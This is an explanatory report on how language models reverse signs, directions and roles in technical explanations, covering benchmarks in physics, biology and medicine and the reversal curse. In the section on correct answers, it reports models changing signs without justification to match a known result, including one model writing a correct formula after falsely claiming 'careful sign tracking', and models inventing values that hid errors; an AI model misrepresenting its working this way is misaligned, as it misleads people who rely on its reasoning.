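# Sign, direction and inversion errors in technical explanations by language models

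## What is an inversion error, and how does it differ from a fabrication?

An inversion error is a statement that names the right things but reverses the relation between them. A language model can give a mostly accurate explanation of a drug, a machine or a contract and still write that a quantity rises when it actually falls, that an effect produces its cause, or that one component does another's job. An inversion need not contain anything invented. This distinguishes it from a fabrication, the better-known kind of error, which is content with no basis in the source or the world, such as an invented paper, name or number.

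Yiqin Fu's *Opus 4.6's Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild* (March 2026) describes two mistakes by Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the leading models. For one of them, Fu had asked the model to compare two ways for a party B to pay a party A. Under the first, A receives a lump sum and nothing more after a certain point; under the second, A shares in continuing revenue. The model correctly said that without a revenue share A has no lasting stake in the venture's success, but then added that "A bears all the risk if sales disappoint." In fact B bears that risk, because A's payment no longer depends on sales.

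In a separate project, Fu told the model to take A's side in reviewing how an arrangement divided risk. Fu's draft placed a liability on A, but other documents showed that it belonged to B. The model identified the mismatch and proposed moving the liability to B, but warned that the change would hurt A, when removing a liability from A helps A.

This is one user's report of two sentences, with the parties anonymised, so it can't show how often such errors happen. Fu does rule out one mundane explanation, that the software had condensed earlier text to save room, because both conversations took place in fresh sessions where this had not yet happened.

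The model also explained its errors. It attributed the payment error to the tendency of a list of disadvantages to escalate, which led it from "no incentive" to "and all risk". It attributed the liability error to a rule of thumb that any change to a draft is a concession, and that concessions hurt one's own side. Both explanations are plausible, but Fu wrote of having "no way of knowing" what had happened, and two papers support that caution. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined 603 sessions in which six leading models explained their judgments of an author's age after learning the answer, and concluded that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process.

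*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. In its tests, models used other models' explanations of themselves to predict those models' behaviour. For the best performers, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Yet the same work records Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model in the series, giving a highly misleading explanation of its choice in a dilemma about pedestrians. The rhetorical slide is therefore a hypothesis. One could test it by asking for the same comparison with no disadvantage listed before the sentence about risk and checking whether the error disappears. Fu reports no such test.

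### Sign errors, direction errors and role swaps

A sign error replaces minus with plus, "decrease" with "increase", or "inhibits" with "activates", and leaves the rest correct. "Insulin raises blood glucose" is a sign error, because insulin lowers it. A direction error reverses a one-way relation. If an application depends on a software library, then "the library depends on the application" is a direction error, and so is any sentence that switches cause and effect. A role swap gives two components each other's function. In a refrigerator, the evaporator absorbs heat from the food compartment and the condenser releases it into the room, so it is a role swap to write that the condenser absorbs the heat and the evaporator releases it.

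Fu's liability example is a sign error, with "hurt" in place of "help". The payment example fits the role swap because if A bears all the risk, B bears none, and each party ends up in the other's position.

Signs and directions can go wrong independently. Suppose A raises B. A sign error gives "A lowers B", a direction error gives "B raises A", and a model that makes both errors writes "B lowers A". All four sentences use the same two names. Graders need to take more care with direction errors, because the reversed sentence is sometimes also true. They have to know whether the relation runs only one way. For example, insulin acts on blood glucose, which in turn acts on insulin release, so "glucose affects insulin" is not an error in this feedback loop.

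Some researchers count direction errors separately. *Enhancing Knowledge Entity Relation Extraction in Abstracts and Full-text Content* (2026), a study of software that extracts relations from academic articles, distinguishes them from errors in resolving pronouns and other back-references, and from misreadings of the context that links two entities. Its direction test uses reversed pairs under relations such as "superclass of" and "part of".

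### Inverse and symmetric relations

Reversing a sentence does not always make it false. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, give the standard definition of an inverse relation:

R⁻¹(x, y) holds exactly when R(y, x) holds.

If a piston is part of an engine, the engine has the piston as a part. These two sentences state the same fact, because "has part" is the inverse of "part of". Converting one into the other requires swapping both the names and the relation, and an inversion error occurs when only one of them is swapped. "The engine is part of the piston" swaps only the names, and "the piston has the engine as a part" swaps only the relation. Signs behave the same way in a simple increasing or decreasing relation. If heating a liquid lowers its viscosity, then cooling it raises the viscosity. When an explanation involves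 several such reversals, an odd number of slips makes the conclusion wrong and an even number leaves it right, so an explanation can contain two mistakes and still reach a correct conclusion.

A symmetric relation, such as "is adjacent to" or "correlates with", holds in both orders or in neither, so a writer cannot get its direction wrong. Causation has a direction, so a writer who moves from "correlates with" to "causes" has to choose one that the correlation did not supply.

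The labels in a test of direction can be ambiguous. Efeoglu and Paschke built a benchmark of 5,457 sentence-level questions for five small open models. One sample question gives a sentence about the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage and asks for the relation "from Aage to Niels Bohr", with "child", "father" and "followed by" as the options. The expected answer is "child", but that label alone can mean "is a child of" or "has as a child". One version of the question prints definitions beside the options. In that version, "child" means that the subject has the object as a child, and "father" means the male parent of the subject. If Aage is the subject, these definitions make "father" correct, and a model that follows them loses the point. A low score on questions like this one therefore need not show that a model misread the sentence.

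A direction error also differs from the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to recall it when asked in the other. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) is about the reversal curse.

### Existing things, few wrong answers, little to notice

Fabrications often fail a simple lookup. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all wrong, and a library catalogue would have exposed every one. An inversion passes the same check, because the insulin, the glucose and the effect of one on the other are all real. Fu's automated checkers tested completeness and factual accuracy, such as whether a quotation existed, but not logic, so every item in "A bears all the risk if sales disappoint" would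 have passed.

The word "hallucination" obscures the difference between inversions and fabrications. Kalai and colleagues use it for any plausible falsehood, including inversions, whereas *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death* distinguishes invented details and sources from statements that are merely incorrect.

The number of available wrong answers differs too. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, and a blind guess is right once in 365 tries. Whether a drug raises or lowers blood pressure, once it is given that the drug does one or the other, has a single wrong answer, and a blind guess is right half the time. Kalai and colleagues prove a bound that shows what this does to error rates. For a question with C possible answers, one of them correct, and no option to abstain,

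error rate ≥ 2 (1 − 1/C) × m.

Here m measures how badly the model separates valid answers from invalid ones. It is the lowest error rate possible on an even mixture of correct and incorrect answers when the only rule is to accept those to which the model gives a probability above some cut-off. A model that knows nothing has m = 1/2. The bound then says that it errs on at least 364 of 365 birthdays but on only half of two-way questions. Ignorance about direction is therefore harder to notice than ignorance about dates, because a model that knows nothing still scores 50% on a two-way test. A score far below 50% suggests that the model does separate the two answers but attaches them the wrong way round.

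The same paper gives an example of a two-way error that doesn't come from a missing fact. An older kind of model, which uses only the previous two words, has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence starting with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and if the two prompts are equally common, it errs at least half the time. The pronoun that determines the answer is in the sentence, but too far back for the model to use. Modern models use far more text, but Fu's cases resemble this example more than they resemble a forgotten birthday, because the materials contained everything needed for the right answer.

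Mistakes are easier to notice when the evidence is on the page. Fu thought that a good high school student would spot both mistakes immediately, which seems right for a contract whose terms are on the page. Mistakes in empirical results are harder to spot. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) showed 171 neuroscience experts published abstracts paired with versions whose findings had been altered. The experts picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 66.2% for answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise on an item. Some of the alterations swapped the roles of two brain regions or changed "decreases" to "increases". Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*,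 describe such changes as minimal.

That figure is at best a rough guide to how well people proofread. The experts were predicting new results, which is harder than checking textbook facts. But they also knew that one version was false and had the true one beside it, and the reader of a chatbot's explanation has neither advantage. The texts did contain usable clues, since fifteen language models of the time averaged 81.4% on the task.

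In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 12,999 sentences in medical notes that a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote from consultation transcripts. The doctors found 191 sentences that the transcripts did not support. Of these, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, which deny a clinically relevant fact. A negation resembles a sign error because it puts "absent" in place of "present". Another 20 sentences were classed as "causality" errors, a class that covers causes the model assumed without support but not reversed ones. Asgari and colleagues, who all worked for Tortus AI, a company that makes such note-taking software, judged negations the most concerning type because a reader without the full consultation may struggle to tell which version is true. The mix of errors varies by setting. *Implementation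 of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, from a Japanese hospital, used the same classes and found six fabrications and no negations among 19 errors.

Omission means leaving a relation unstated or a question unanswered, as when a model writes "I don't know whether it rises or falls." An omission asserts nothing, so it cannot by itself point a reader the wrong way as a wrong verb does, although leaving an allergy out of a medical note can still do harm. For medical notes, *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* applies the term to important information that the reference text contains and the generated text lacks. Asgari and colleagues found omissions more common than unsupported sentences, but rated only 16.7% of omissions as major, meaning able to change diagnosis or treatment, against 44% of unsupported sentences.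 OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the same theme as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, counts a declined answer separately from an error and treats the error as worse.

### How a model arrives at a word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token from the tokens before it. To write an answer, it predicts one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Once it has written "raises", it predicts every later token from text that includes that word.

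A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before making a prediction. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token position. Each layer updates the hidden state, partly by drawing on those at other positions. By the last layer, the hidden state at the final position has to contain whatever the model will use to choose between "raises" and "lowers". Researchers can intervene during this computation. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, replaces one component's output at the position just before the model writes a sign, then checks which sign the model writes.

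The last step turns the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To convert logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If "raises" has a logit of 3 and "lowers" a logit of 2, "raises" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely. Counting only those two words, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. A shift of a little more than one point toward "lowers" would make it the more likely word and could leave the rest of the sentence unchanged.

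A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. A probe trained on enough examples labelled "increase" and "decrease" may learn to tell the two apart in new cases. Success shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it when writing.

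Researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for probes and other error detectors. It is the chance that a detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer. For example, two errors and two correct answers can be matched into four error-correct pairs, and a detector that scores the error higher in three of them has an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

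## How often do models invert relations in scientific and technical work?

Researchers who classify errors in realistic scientific output seldom count inversions separately. Most group lost minus signs with arithmetic slips, and several examine only wrong answers, so their figures give only rough limits on how often inversions occur. On hard particle physics problems, the classes of error that include sign slips were the deciding error in about 2% of all answers from the stronger models and about 10% from the weaker ones. Reversed directions in biology, medicine and data analysis are harder to count because the scoring often treats a reversed relation as a missing one.

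### Signs in physics calculations

Pozsgay and Vona (2026), in *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, describe such errors in research. The two physicists asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to solve three quantum spin chains (rows of tiny magnets that interact with their neighbours) that had no published solutions. The Bethe Ansatz, a method from 1931, treats flipped magnets as particles and yields equations for their momenta.

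ChatGPT solved all three chains but made mistakes on the way. A typical mistake, similar to a role swap, was to put two momenta in the wrong order in the S-matrix, which describes how two particles scatter off each other. Another was a sign error, an extra minus sign in the equations. ChatGPT corrected its mistakes once Pozsgay and Vona pointed them out. They don't report how many it made, but they remark that a human researcher could easily make the same ones before settling all the conventions.

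The researchers caught wrong equations by comparing the predicted energies with energies computed directly for short chains. When they left this comparison to the model, it sometimes invented energy values, but in their runs it did so only when the derivation already contained a mistake that correct values would have exposed. Invented values can therefore hide an earlier error, though the researchers don't report whether the hidden errors were inversions.

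Conventions cause similar trouble in thermodynamics. Work done on a gas is positive under one convention and negative under another, and a solution that mixes the two can conclude that a gas does net work on the piston compressing it. In *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) treat inconsistent signs as a separate class of error, which is unusual. They posed 22 problems three times each to five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and le Chat. GPT-3.5 produced nothing meaningful on the nine harder problems, which leaves about 300 answers.

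Trained experts graded those answers like exam scripts, with half a point for each correct step, partly because a correct number can come from faulty reasoning. This is the best way to find a sign error in the middle of a derivation, but it is slow, and Loubet and colleagues acknowledge that the effort required limits the size of any such study. Larger studies mostly use another model to do the sorting.

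*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 39 models, some released as late as September 2026, on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. Twelve models scored above 95%. Claude Opus 5 assigned each wrong answer to one of four classes, and sign errors can fall into at least two of them.

In a calculation error, the model uses the right method but loses a sign or a factor. In a strong-prior error, the model gives a familiar textbook result instead of following the conventions stated in the problem or its own derivation. To identify strong-prior errors, the classifier is instructed to check whether the answer would have been correct if the model had kept to the problem's terms or its own working.

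In one example, the problem asked for a conserved charge and fixed its normalisation. Kimi K3 derived the correct expression,

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

and then multiplied it by e so that the first term would be the usual electric charge. That made the answer wrong. This is an error of scale, but Liu and colleagues also mention a model that derived a quantity in the specified convention and then flipped its sign. A model that does this hasn't lost track of the algebra, so more careful calculation would not help it.

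Strong-prior errors made up 23.4% of failures in the better-scoring half of the models and 13.4% in the rest. Calculation errors made up 21.6% and 18.6%. The better models still made fewer strong-prior errors overall. Based on the published accuracies, the top 20 models got about 75 of 1,500 answers wrong and the other 19 got about 460 of 1,425 wrong, so strong-prior errors accounted for about 1% of all answers in the first group and 4% in the second. They are a larger share of the better models' failures because the difference in conceptual errors between the two groups was proportionally even larger.

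These shares depend heavily on the classifier, Opus 5. Three human experts checked 60 responses and agreed with Opus 5 on correctness 98% of the time, but they did not check the error classes. Opus 5 also had to choose only one class per answer and looked first for a missing or misdirected final answer, so a response with a sign error and no boxed result would count as a failure to follow instructions.

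Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PHYSELITE*, tested 18 models on 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems. They also classified 100 wrong answers that Claude Opus 4.6, the model in Fu's two examples, gave, but do not say whether people or a model did the classifying. Algebraic and symbolic errors, which include sign errors, accounted for 18%. Misreading the physical set-up (31%) and misapplying a law (25%) were more common.

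The boundaries between these classes are loose. The paper's example of an algebraic error is a solution that enters a radius of 18 centimetres as 18 metres, which would be a numerical mistake under its own definitions. The six published shares also add up to 101%, which is odd for 100 answers. Xu and colleagues do name sign handling as a typical cause of derivations failing only at the last step. This pattern was most frequent in Claude Opus 4.6, at 7.8%.

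*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors into four broad classes, with a fixed rule that changes the label "sign error" to "mathematical". The researchers tried finer labels but gave them up because their classifiers often switched labels from one run to the next, and expert reviewers often found both labels equally valid.

The examples show that sign errors can still fall into different categories. One model made what counts as a factual error when it recalled a standard matrix identity as (γ⁵)² = −I instead of +I. Another solution correctly derived that an amplitude grows as z² but then concluded that it scales as z⁻², a logical error that reverses the behaviour at large z.

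The category meant for sign errors therefore misses some of them and includes many errors of other kinds. Before further training, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that Woodward and colleagues used made 0.50 major mathematical errors per failed attempt on ten problems. That rate may not apply to other problems, because they chose the ten on which further training had helped most.

### Directions in biology, data analysis and medicine

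Cell biologists describe signalling as a network in which one molecule activates or inhibits another, so every connection has a direction and a sign. In *Benchmarking biochemical networks generated by large language models*, Tewari, Dahl and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild three such networks. Scientists had assembled the originals by hand from the literature and tested them against experiments. The three networks cover the enlargement of heart muscle cells, the activation of fibroblasts (cells that produce connective tissue) and the response of cells to mechanical force.

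Each model received the list of genes and proteins in a network and worked through it 20 entries at a time. It named direct interactions, giving a source, a target and either "stimulation" or "inhibition" for each. Each model was run ten times on each network, producing 90 networks.

The models recovered 24 to 65% of the curated connections. They did well on well-known pathways and on the first steps, where a signal molecule binds its receptor. They did worse on downstream gene regulation, which depends more on cell type. Tewari and colleagues then turned the networks into simulations and compared these with experiments in which researchers had disturbed a cell and measured the response.

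| Network | Curated connections recovered | Responses predicted, models' networks | Responses predicted, curated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart muscle enlargement | 38–64% | 6–33% | 95% |
| Fibroblast activation | 24–60% | 17–22% | 82% |
| Response to force | 29–65% | 6–15% | 78% |

Because a simulated cell can also show no response, a score far below 50% does not suggest reversed answers here, as it would on a two-way question. One missing link in a chain is enough to stop a signal. The main simulations kept only connections that the curated network also contained, so invented links could not have caused the failures. Tewari and colleagues think gaps in critical pathways were the likely cause. When they put the discarded connections back, accuracy rose substantially only for the fibroblast network.

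The scoring doesn't separate reversed connections from missing ones. The heart network has 106 nodes and is scored on 106², or 11,236, possible connections, with "A acts on B" and "B acts on A" counted separately. A model that reverses a connection therefore gets one miss and one false positive, the same as if it had omitted one relation and invented another. The scoring may also ignore signs. A match is defined only by whether a connection is present, so an inhibition labelled as a stimulation could count as recovered. The supplementary figures use the same division into true and false positives and negatives.

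When a journal reviewer asked for the accuracy of direction and sign, Tewari and colleagues replied by comparing overall proportions. In the heart network, 13.6% of the curated connections are inhibitory, compared with 8.3 to 10.7% of those the models proposed, and Tewari and colleagues judged any bias to be minimal. This comparison doesn't measure how many individual signs were wrong, because a model that mislabels ten stimulations and ten inhibitions ends up with the same proportions as one that makes no mistakes. Sign accuracy would also need a careful baseline, because only 26 of the 191 curated connections are inhibitory, and a model that always answered "stimulation" would get 86% of the signs right.

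In the same study's second test, on the core metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, the models recovered 64 to 91% of 66 reactions. The matching procedure gives a reaction's inputs negative numbers and its outputs positive ones, so a reaction written backwards fails to match even if it runs both ways in the cell. GPT-5.2 Pro failed to capture the phosphoglycerate kinase and phosphoglycerate mutase reactions, two reversible steps in the breakdown of sugar. The score can't show whether the model left them out or wrote them backwards.

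*Benchmarking large language models for identifying transcription factor regulatory interactions* (Noel, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) ran a related test of older models on 8,432 known pairs of a gene and a protein that regulates it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's balanced accuracy, which gives each category of answer equal weight, was 48.2% for one-way relations. Excluding pairs whose type of regulation is unknown raised accuracy to nearly 70% in some cases. Much of the apparent error may therefore come from gaps in the reference data, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were reversals.

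In data analysis, a model has to find the relation before it can state it. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions about scientific datasets. Most of the datasets were synthetic, so that the correct answers followed from known equations. The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 58% of the open-ended questions correctly.

Shi and colleagues then recorded the first error in each failed analysis, at one of five stages: the scope of the question, the choice of variables, the method, the relationship between variables, and the conclusion. A relationship error means getting the existence, direction, strength or structure of a relation wrong. Among the cases where such an error could occur, the rate was 32.1% on questions about mechanisms and 29.9% on exploratory questions. These rates combine all four kinds of error. On the exploratory questions,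 the typical failure was mistaking noise for a pattern, which is closer to fabrication than to inversion.

They also found that relationship errors persist as models improve, while errors of scope and variable choice decline. They recorded only the first error, which could explain part of this. When a weak model picks the wrong variables, any later relationship error goes uncounted. Stronger models pick the right variables more often, so more of their relationship errors are counted. The finding shows that relations remain difficult for good models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not that these models reverse relations as often as weaker ones do.

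In medicine, a reversed conclusion can make a helpful treatment appear harmful. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, compared answers from eight models and research agents with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from all relevant studies on a medical question. The systems could search the web, but a filter hid the reviews. GPT-5.1 split each answer into single facts, and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled each fact as supported by the review, contradicted by it or not supported.

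Their measure of precision penalises contradictions twice:

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted).

If an answer contains ten facts, of which six are supported and two contradicted, its precision is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The overall score combines precision with coverage of the review's conclusions. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, scored 0.337 out of 1, but an answer can score that low by leaving out conclusions.

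A reversed effect should be labeled "Contradicted", but a wrong claim about the strength of the evidence could get the same label. In a small manual analysis of failures, Jung and colleagues list reversed direction of effect as one failure mode. This shows that such reversals occur, but a small set of failures isn't enough to estimate how often. Even the three labels are hard to apply, as two medical experts agreed with each other on only 69% of facts, about as often as they agreed with the model.

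### What rate can one state?

Two physics tests have usable figures. For each, multiplying the share of wrong answers by the share of failures that fall into classes that include sign errors gives the maximum share of answers that sign errors in those classes could have made wrong.

| Models and test | Answers wrong | Classes that include sign errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better half, quantum field theory (Liu and colleagues) | about 5% | calculation and strong-prior: 45% of failures | about 2% |
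| Other models, quantum field theory (Liu and colleagues) | about 33% | calculation and strong-prior: 32% of failures | about 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, olympiad physics (Xu and colleagues) | 72% | algebraic and symbolic: 18% of failures | about 13% |

The true rates of sign errors are probably well below these figures, because the same classes also include lost factors, dropped terms and wrong simplifications. One experiment suggests that the olympiad figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Algebraic and numerical errors together account for about 17% of all Claude Opus 4.6's answers. When Xu and colleagues gave the model a Python interpreter, which can do both algebra and numerical calculation, its score on 400 problems rose by 15 percentage points. The comparison is rough because those 400 problems had a higher proportion of numerical and equation answers than the full set.

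Counts of failed answers also miss inversions that leave the final result intact, yet readers of an explanation rely on its steps as well as its result. Pozsgay and Vona found wrong intermediate formulas in solutions whose final formulas were right. Liu and colleagues checked for this systematically by asking Opus 5 whether the working in each correct answer supported the result. An answer fails this check if two sign errors cancel, or if the answering model changes a sign without justification to match a known result.

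On average, 7.2% of correct answers failed this test. Llama models failed it 20 to 40% of the time, and several of the strongest models almost never did. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge of a theory, which depends on a parameter λ. Its working gave 2 for every value of λ, but the model then wrote down the correct formula after the words "After careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". The 7.2% is approximate, because human experts agreed with Opus 5's verdicts on such cases only 73% of the time. It also covers every kind of unsupported step.

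In the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues checked, about one sentence in 230 wrongly denied a clinically relevant fact. This is the closest thing to a true rate because it is a share of all sentences, including the correct ones. However, summarising a conversation is easier than explaining a mechanism from memory.

Purpose-built tests such as LinAlg-Bench and EconCausal isolate signs, but their scores depend on the questions their makers chose. To measure the rate in ordinary explanations, someone would have to sample text and mark every stated relation as correct, reversed, wrong in sign or wrong in some other way. Much of the material needed to do this for signalling networks already exists. Tewari and colleagues have published the models' predictions, with a source, target and action for each connection, and anyone could compare them with the curated networks one connection at a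 time.

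## Why can a model that learned a fact in one order fail to give it in the other?

A language model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to say who or what B is. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. It can directly account for few backwards explanations, because the model usually fails to recall the fact when asked in the other order, rather than stating it backwards.

### The original experiments

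Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities that no model could have read about, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". The training sentences put the name first for 30 of these celebrities and the description first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences (continued its training on them) and asked it questions in both orders. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered as follows.

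| Order in the training sentences | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is low partly because answers had to match word for word, which is harder for a description than for a name. The scores of zero could have hidden some partial learning, so the researchers also checked whether the model gave the right name a higher probability than a random one. They detected no difference in 12 training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. The training data also included 30 other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can run either way. Neither this nor a larger dataset of 40,000 documents helped.

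A second experiment tested GPT-4 on real people. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. Across 1,000 celebrities, it named 79% of the parents. When the researchers then asked about only the parents it had named, it gave the celebrity child 33% of the time. The usual comparison of 79% with 33% understates the gap, because GPT-4's forward score on the pairs tested in reverse was 100%. The scoring was also lenient, since one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success.

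The celebrity test is weaker evidence than the test with invented names, because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. They suspected that few texts mention the parent first. Fame may also matter, since *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) attributes differences between logically equivalent facts to how often each entity appears in the training data. GPT-4 might also have withheld information about private individuals, but Llama-1 models that had not been trained to withhold information showed the same gap.

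### Newer models

The gap is much smaller in recent models, at least for facts on Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but none of the leading models of late 2026. The answer to a direct question was whatever came second in the source text, and the answer to a reverse question was whatever came first. To separate failures of recall from facts a model had never learned, the study compared the two kinds of question only on facts that the model could complete when given the original passage up to the missing words.

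When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of these facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. Reasoning cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Without reasoning, all of the 13 models except Gemini 2.5 Flash had some gap. These figures don't show how much models have improved since GPT-4, because the parents of celebrities are more obscure than most subjects of Wikipedia articles, and many Wikipedia facts probably also appear elsewhere in the other order.

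In multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and that only recall fails. But a multiple-choice prompt already contains the right name. A model with only the forward association could recall what it learned about each option and pick the one that fits the description. Berglund and colleagues' probability test compared candidate names without printing them in the prompt, and the right name was no more probable than the others. Reasoning may help in a similar way to multiple choice, since a model can write down possible names and check each one in the forward direction.

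Readers can test a current model by following *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse*, which recommends using minor celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. The tester first checks that the model can name the celebrity's parent, then asks for the parent's child in a new conversation that doesn't mention the celebrity's name. In the same conversation, the model could copy the name from the earlier question.

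### What one training step changes

Training on the sentence "A is B" raises P(B | A), the probability of B given A, because the model learns to predict B after A. A reverse question depends on P(A | B), and the model never has to predict A after B in that sentence.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this failure in a very simple model that reads one token and predicts the next. In the simplest case, the model has a separate weight W(x, y) for every ordered pair of tokens, which is the logit of y after the model reads x. The training loss, −log P(B | A), falls as B becomes more likely after A, and it depends only on the weights that start from A. Training therefore raises W(A, B), lowers the other weights that start from A, and leaves W(B, A) unchanged.

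Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and every weight starts at zero, so each token has a predicted probability of 25%. One training step of size 1 adds 0.75 to W(A, B) and subtracts 0.25 from the other three weights that start from A. P(B | A) rises to about 48%, while P(A | B) stays at 25%.

Larger models don't keep a separate weight for every pair. They represent tokens as vectors, so a change made for one token can affect others. Zhu and colleagues show that this overlap helps very little when the vectors are long and random, because such vectors are nearly perpendicular. For a fact that the model sees in one order only, they prove that

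reverse loss now / reverse loss at the start ≥ (training loss now / training loss at the start)^ε,

where ε can be very close to zero if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training loss to a thousandth of its starting value still leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of where it began. The proof allows the training data to contain every other fact in both orders, so examples of reversal don't rescue the remaining one. *RECALL* (2025) reports the same failure in an experiment with 20,000 artificial tokens as entities. The model saw every forward fact and half of the reversed ones, but could not produce the other half.

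Researchers have only sketched the mechanism for full-sized models. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's internal representation of A, but doesn't add information about A to its representation of B, even though this would be useful later. They also cite evidence from ordinary training that, in models of up to 52 billion parameters, texts with A before B influenced the prediction of B from A far more than texts with B before A did.

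### Order or binding?

A model might fail to reverse "A is the father of B" because it never learned that "son of" is the inverse of "father of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* tests this with small GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on synthetic families. The training text included both relations for many families, which gave the models a chance to learn the rule. For the test families, it included only one, such as "A is the father of B".

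A model trained on "A is the father of B" needs the inverse relation to answer "Who is the son of A?", but A still comes before B, as it did in training. The models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly. Accuracy was far lower when the question named B and the answer was A. It dropped similarly for symmetric relations such as "friend of", although reversing them requires no knowledge of an inverse. The gap almost vanished for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. These results suggest that the models fail because of the order of the names, not because they don't know what "father" and "son" mean.

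The 95% accuracy depends on a small training set of about 2,000 families. With 200,000 families, accuracy on the same questions fell below 5%, probably because the models were too small to memorise so many names. The researchers didn't measure the gap between the two orders in any model already trained on ordinary text.

Wang and Sun (2025) argue in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* that left-to-right training isn't enough to explain the curse. They gave every entity its own learned vector in place of a name made of tokens. A standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, could then reverse facts it had seen in only one direction, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so it is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes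 second. When the same entities had two-token names, like a first name and a surname, accuracy was 0.0% at every model depth they tried.

One explanation is a failure of binding, the linking of pieces of information into one concept. A transformer represents a name in the question in its lower layers and a name it is about to write in its upper layers. Ordinary training doesn't force the two representations to match. A model that can name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother may therefore be unable to use that fact when her name is in the question.

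Similar names make this worse. Suppose that two entities a and b activate the same layer with patterns α and β. In Wang and Sun's simplified analysis, a training step changes the representation of a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² (∂L/∂a) − η(α·β) (∂L/∂b),

where L is the loss and η the step size. The first term is the update that a should receive. The second comes from b, and it disappears only if the two patterns do not overlap. To test the theory, Wang and Sun had their model predict representations of entities in place of tokens, which links the two roles. It could then reverse facts, but its performance fell as more entities shared each name token, and deeper versions dropped to near zero when 20 did. The design also depends on the researchers knowing in advance where in the network an entity's representation sits.

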